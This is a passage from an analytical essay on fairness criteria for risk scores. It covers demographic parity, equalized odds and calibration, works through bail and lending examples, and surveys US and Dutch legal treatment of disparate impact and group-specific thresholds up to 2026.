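The court treats any two people with the same risk alike, but the demographic parity gap is still 30 points and the equalized odds gap is 31. To close the demographic parity gap, the court could detain 300 people in group B with a 20% risk, while releasing everyone in group A with that risk. It could instead release 300 people in group A with a 70% risk. To close only the false positive rate gap, it would have to detain about 164 of the low-risk people in group B or release about 343 of the high-risk people in group A.

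*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a case in which doctors screen everyone whose estimated risk of diabetes exceeds 1.5%, and the false negative rate differs between racial groups. Setting separate thresholds to equalize that rate would mean screening some relatively low-risk White patients and passing over some relatively high-risk Asian patients, which would harm people in both groups.

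Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that equal false positive rates have nothing to do with fairness as such. In the COMPAS data, Black defendants have the higher false positive rate, so equalizing the rates would require a higher risk threshold for them. This would keep some of them out of jail if the threshold determined detention, but it would deny some of them money if a programme instead gave cash to people at high risk of re-arrest. For Long, a procedure is fair when its threshold is chosen by giving proper weight to the interests of everyone who may suffer from a mistake.

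In a later version of Corbett-Davies and Goel's paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues prove a stronger claim. For natural families of goals, common fairness criteria almost always lead to policies that are worse on every goal than some available alternative. A college that followed several of these criteria would admit a class both less diverse and less well prepared than one it could have chosen directly. They add that essentially the same critique applies to approximate standards, so setting a tolerance does not avoid the problem.

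### Replies to the objection

The objection assumes that the decision-maker knows people's risk. A score trained on arrests estimates the risk of arrest, and two people with the same score may differ in how likely they are to commit a crime. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that such scores can overstate the risk for minorities. Where they do, a single threshold on the score is a stricter standard for the group that police watch more closely.

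Scores can also be less informative for one group. If a lender has little credit history for group B, creditworthy applicants in that group get middling scores, and a lender using a single threshold rejects many of them. This can produce an equalized odds gap, but so can a real difference in risk. Better data on group B would help these applicants more directly than a lower threshold.

A calibrated score with one threshold for everyone can also produce equal error rates when base rates differ, contrary to Long's claim that the group with the higher base rate must have a higher false positive rate. Suppose the base rates are 45% and 30%, and a model has a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups. Among the people it flags, 74% in the first group and 60% in the second have a positive outcome. Among the rest, the shares are 23% and 14%. A score that assigns people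 these percentages is calibrated, and a threshold of 50% gives both groups the same error rates.

*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) works out when calibrated scores can give equal error rates across groups, and gives an algorithm that searches for the most accurate such score. Applied to COMPAS, the method could eliminate the error-rate disparities and keep the scores calibrated. In a test on lending, it raised both profit and creditworthy people's chances of getting a loan, compared with leaving out sensitive features.

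A calibrated score can leave out differences in risk between individuals, which weakens this reply. In the example, everyone the model flags in the first group gets a score of 74%, even if some have a risk of 95% and others 55%. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare a similar strategy to redlining. A bank that judged applicants only by neighbourhood could have calibrated scores and still refuse creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk areas. Critics can therefore say that applying the same threshold to everyone is not equal treatment when the score ignores such differences.

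Corbett-Davies and Goel also allow exceptions to a single threshold, because detaining a Black defendant might harm society more than detaining a white one, and separate lending standards might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run. Both are reasons to choose thresholds by their consequences, and the thresholds with the best consequences may not close either gap.

### A lending decision

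The lender's choice depends on how a bad loan affects the borrower. One case has 2,000 applicants in each group, with base rates of 50% and 20%, and uses the two sets of thresholds from the earlier compromise example.

| People approved | Equalized odds | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, would repay | 700 | 625 |
| Group A, would default | 200 | 125 |
| Group B, would repay | 280 | 310 |
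| Group B, would default | 320 | 440 |

Moving from equalized odds to demographic parity gives loans to 30 more creditworthy people in group B and to 120 more who will default. Group B gains overall only if the benefit of a loan to someone who repays is more than four times the harm of a default.

That could be true of a small credit card. In *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) think that refusing a card to someone who deserves it does more social harm than giving one to someone who can't repay. However, the cost ratio they give for this case implies the opposite. It is much less likely to be true of a mortgage, because the borrower may lose a home. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that borrowers who default also pay fees and have trouble getting credit later.

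For a mortgage lender with good repayment records, the demographic parity gap is the better one to leave open. Equal true positive rates give creditworthy applicants in each group the same chance of approval, and equal false positive rates keep the lender from concentrating unaffordable loans in one group. If the records cover only approved applicants, the lender can't measure either rate properly, and a gap in approval rates is a reason to investigate how it made those decisions.

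### A detention decision

In a bail hearing, a false positive sends someone to jail who would not have been re-arrested, and a false negative releases someone who will be. Corbett-Davies and Goel derive the threshold from these costs. A court should detain a defendant when

risk ≥ cost of detention / benefit of preventing the crime.

If preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining someone does harm, the threshold is 50%, as in the example above. If it did less than about 1.4 times as much, the threshold would exceed 70% and the court would release everyone. If it did more than five times as much, the threshold would fall below 20% and the court would detain everyone. Both gaps would be zero in either case, although the defendants and their risk estimates would be the same. A small gap therefore doesn't show that a court has weighed the two mistakes properly.

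Closing the demographic parity gap is particularly hard to defend here if the court does it by detaining more people. Of the 300 additional low-risk defendants it would detain from group B, about 240 would not have been re-arrested if released. Releasing 300 high-risk defendants from group A instead would avoid about 90 unnecessary detentions but lead to about 210 re-arrests.

A court mainly worried about jailing people needlessly should watch the FPR gap, preferably for violent re-arrests, because a difference in detention rates doesn't show who was detained by mistake. Wu and colleagues propose minimizing a weighted sum of errors while keeping the groups' false negative rates within a small tolerance. In a bail decision, this would limit differences in how often the court releases people who go on to reoffend, but not differences in needless detention. Their illustration instead limits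 the demographic parity gap, capping the difference in predicted recidivism between racial groups at 5%.

### What rules measure

US disparate impact law starts by comparing selection rates but doesn't require them to be equal. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that promoted only workers with a high school diploma, because the rule excluded many Black employees and had little to do with job performance. The disparity would have been lawful if the diploma had been necessary for the job. The four-fifths rule is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. According to Mondaq, an employer whose procedure has an adverse impact must show through a formal study that the procedure is related to the job.

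Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law. Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, directed them to give enforcement low priority (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program). The Department of Justice (2025) then removed disparate-impact liability from its rules for recipients of federal funds, and the Department of Transportation did the same in 2026.

In employment, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded on 9 June 2026 that the EEOC's current reading of the disparate-impact provisions, including the Uniform Guidelines, is unconstitutional. OPM, the federal personnel office, dropped the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations in July. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive rules in November 2026, effective January 2027. By October the proposal was under White House review, according to Law360's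 *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and these steps do not repeal that statute. A Justice Department opinion does not bind the courts, so workers can still sue, and an employer that ignores selection rates because the agencies do is taking a legal risk.

A Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for disparate-impact liability. This reverses the agency's earlier position. A former CFPB official told Bloomberg Government that courts may well reject the rule. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) predicts the largest effects on credit cards, personal loans and most car loans. Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and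 some states, such as New Jersey, have their own laws.

Rules about error rates are much rarer. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues mention a 2019 bill in Idaho that would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups, but it never passed.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights' framework for profiling systems also relies on selection rates. The test is whether each group's share of the people picked for closer investigation matches its share of the population. If a group makes up 25% of the population, it should make up 25% of the people selected. Bargh and colleagues prove that this is the same as demographic parity.

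They object to leaving out error rates because a wrongful investigation can do lasting harm. They also argue that checking a model during training is not enough, because the people an agency later uses it on may have different base rates. The framework's choice is understandable, as agencies usually learn the truth only about the people they investigate. An agency could also investigate a random sample to estimate base rates and error rates for each group.

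### Whether separate thresholds are lawful

The most effective correction in the experiments was to set a separate threshold for each group, but US employers and lenders mostly cannot do this when the groups are races or sexes. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has forbidden employers to use different cut-off scores on employment-related tests based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex in any part of a credit transaction. Its main exception is for special credit programmes that serve disadvantaged groups. A 2026 rule narrowed that exception by prohibiting or restricting targeting by characteristics such as race, sex or religion, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*.

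Corbett-Davies and Goel explain that decisions by courts and other public bodies are presumptively suspect and trigger heightened judicial scrutiny when they are based explicitly on race or sex. The law is less clear about risk tools that take sex into account. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended less than 50% of the time and men with the same score more than 60%, so a single cut-off on the score is stricter for women. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court approved the use of sex-specific tools because they improve accuracy, but it did not decide whether they violate equal protection. The purpose of these tools is to make the same score mean the same risk for women and men, which differs from setting thresholds to equalize error rates.

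A developer could instead switch from logistic regression to a random forest, or choose better features, and apply one cut-off to everyone. This may still leave some legal doubt if the developer chose the model for its effect on racial gaps. According to OPM, the Justice Department objected that the Uniform Guidelines encourage race-conscious decisions.
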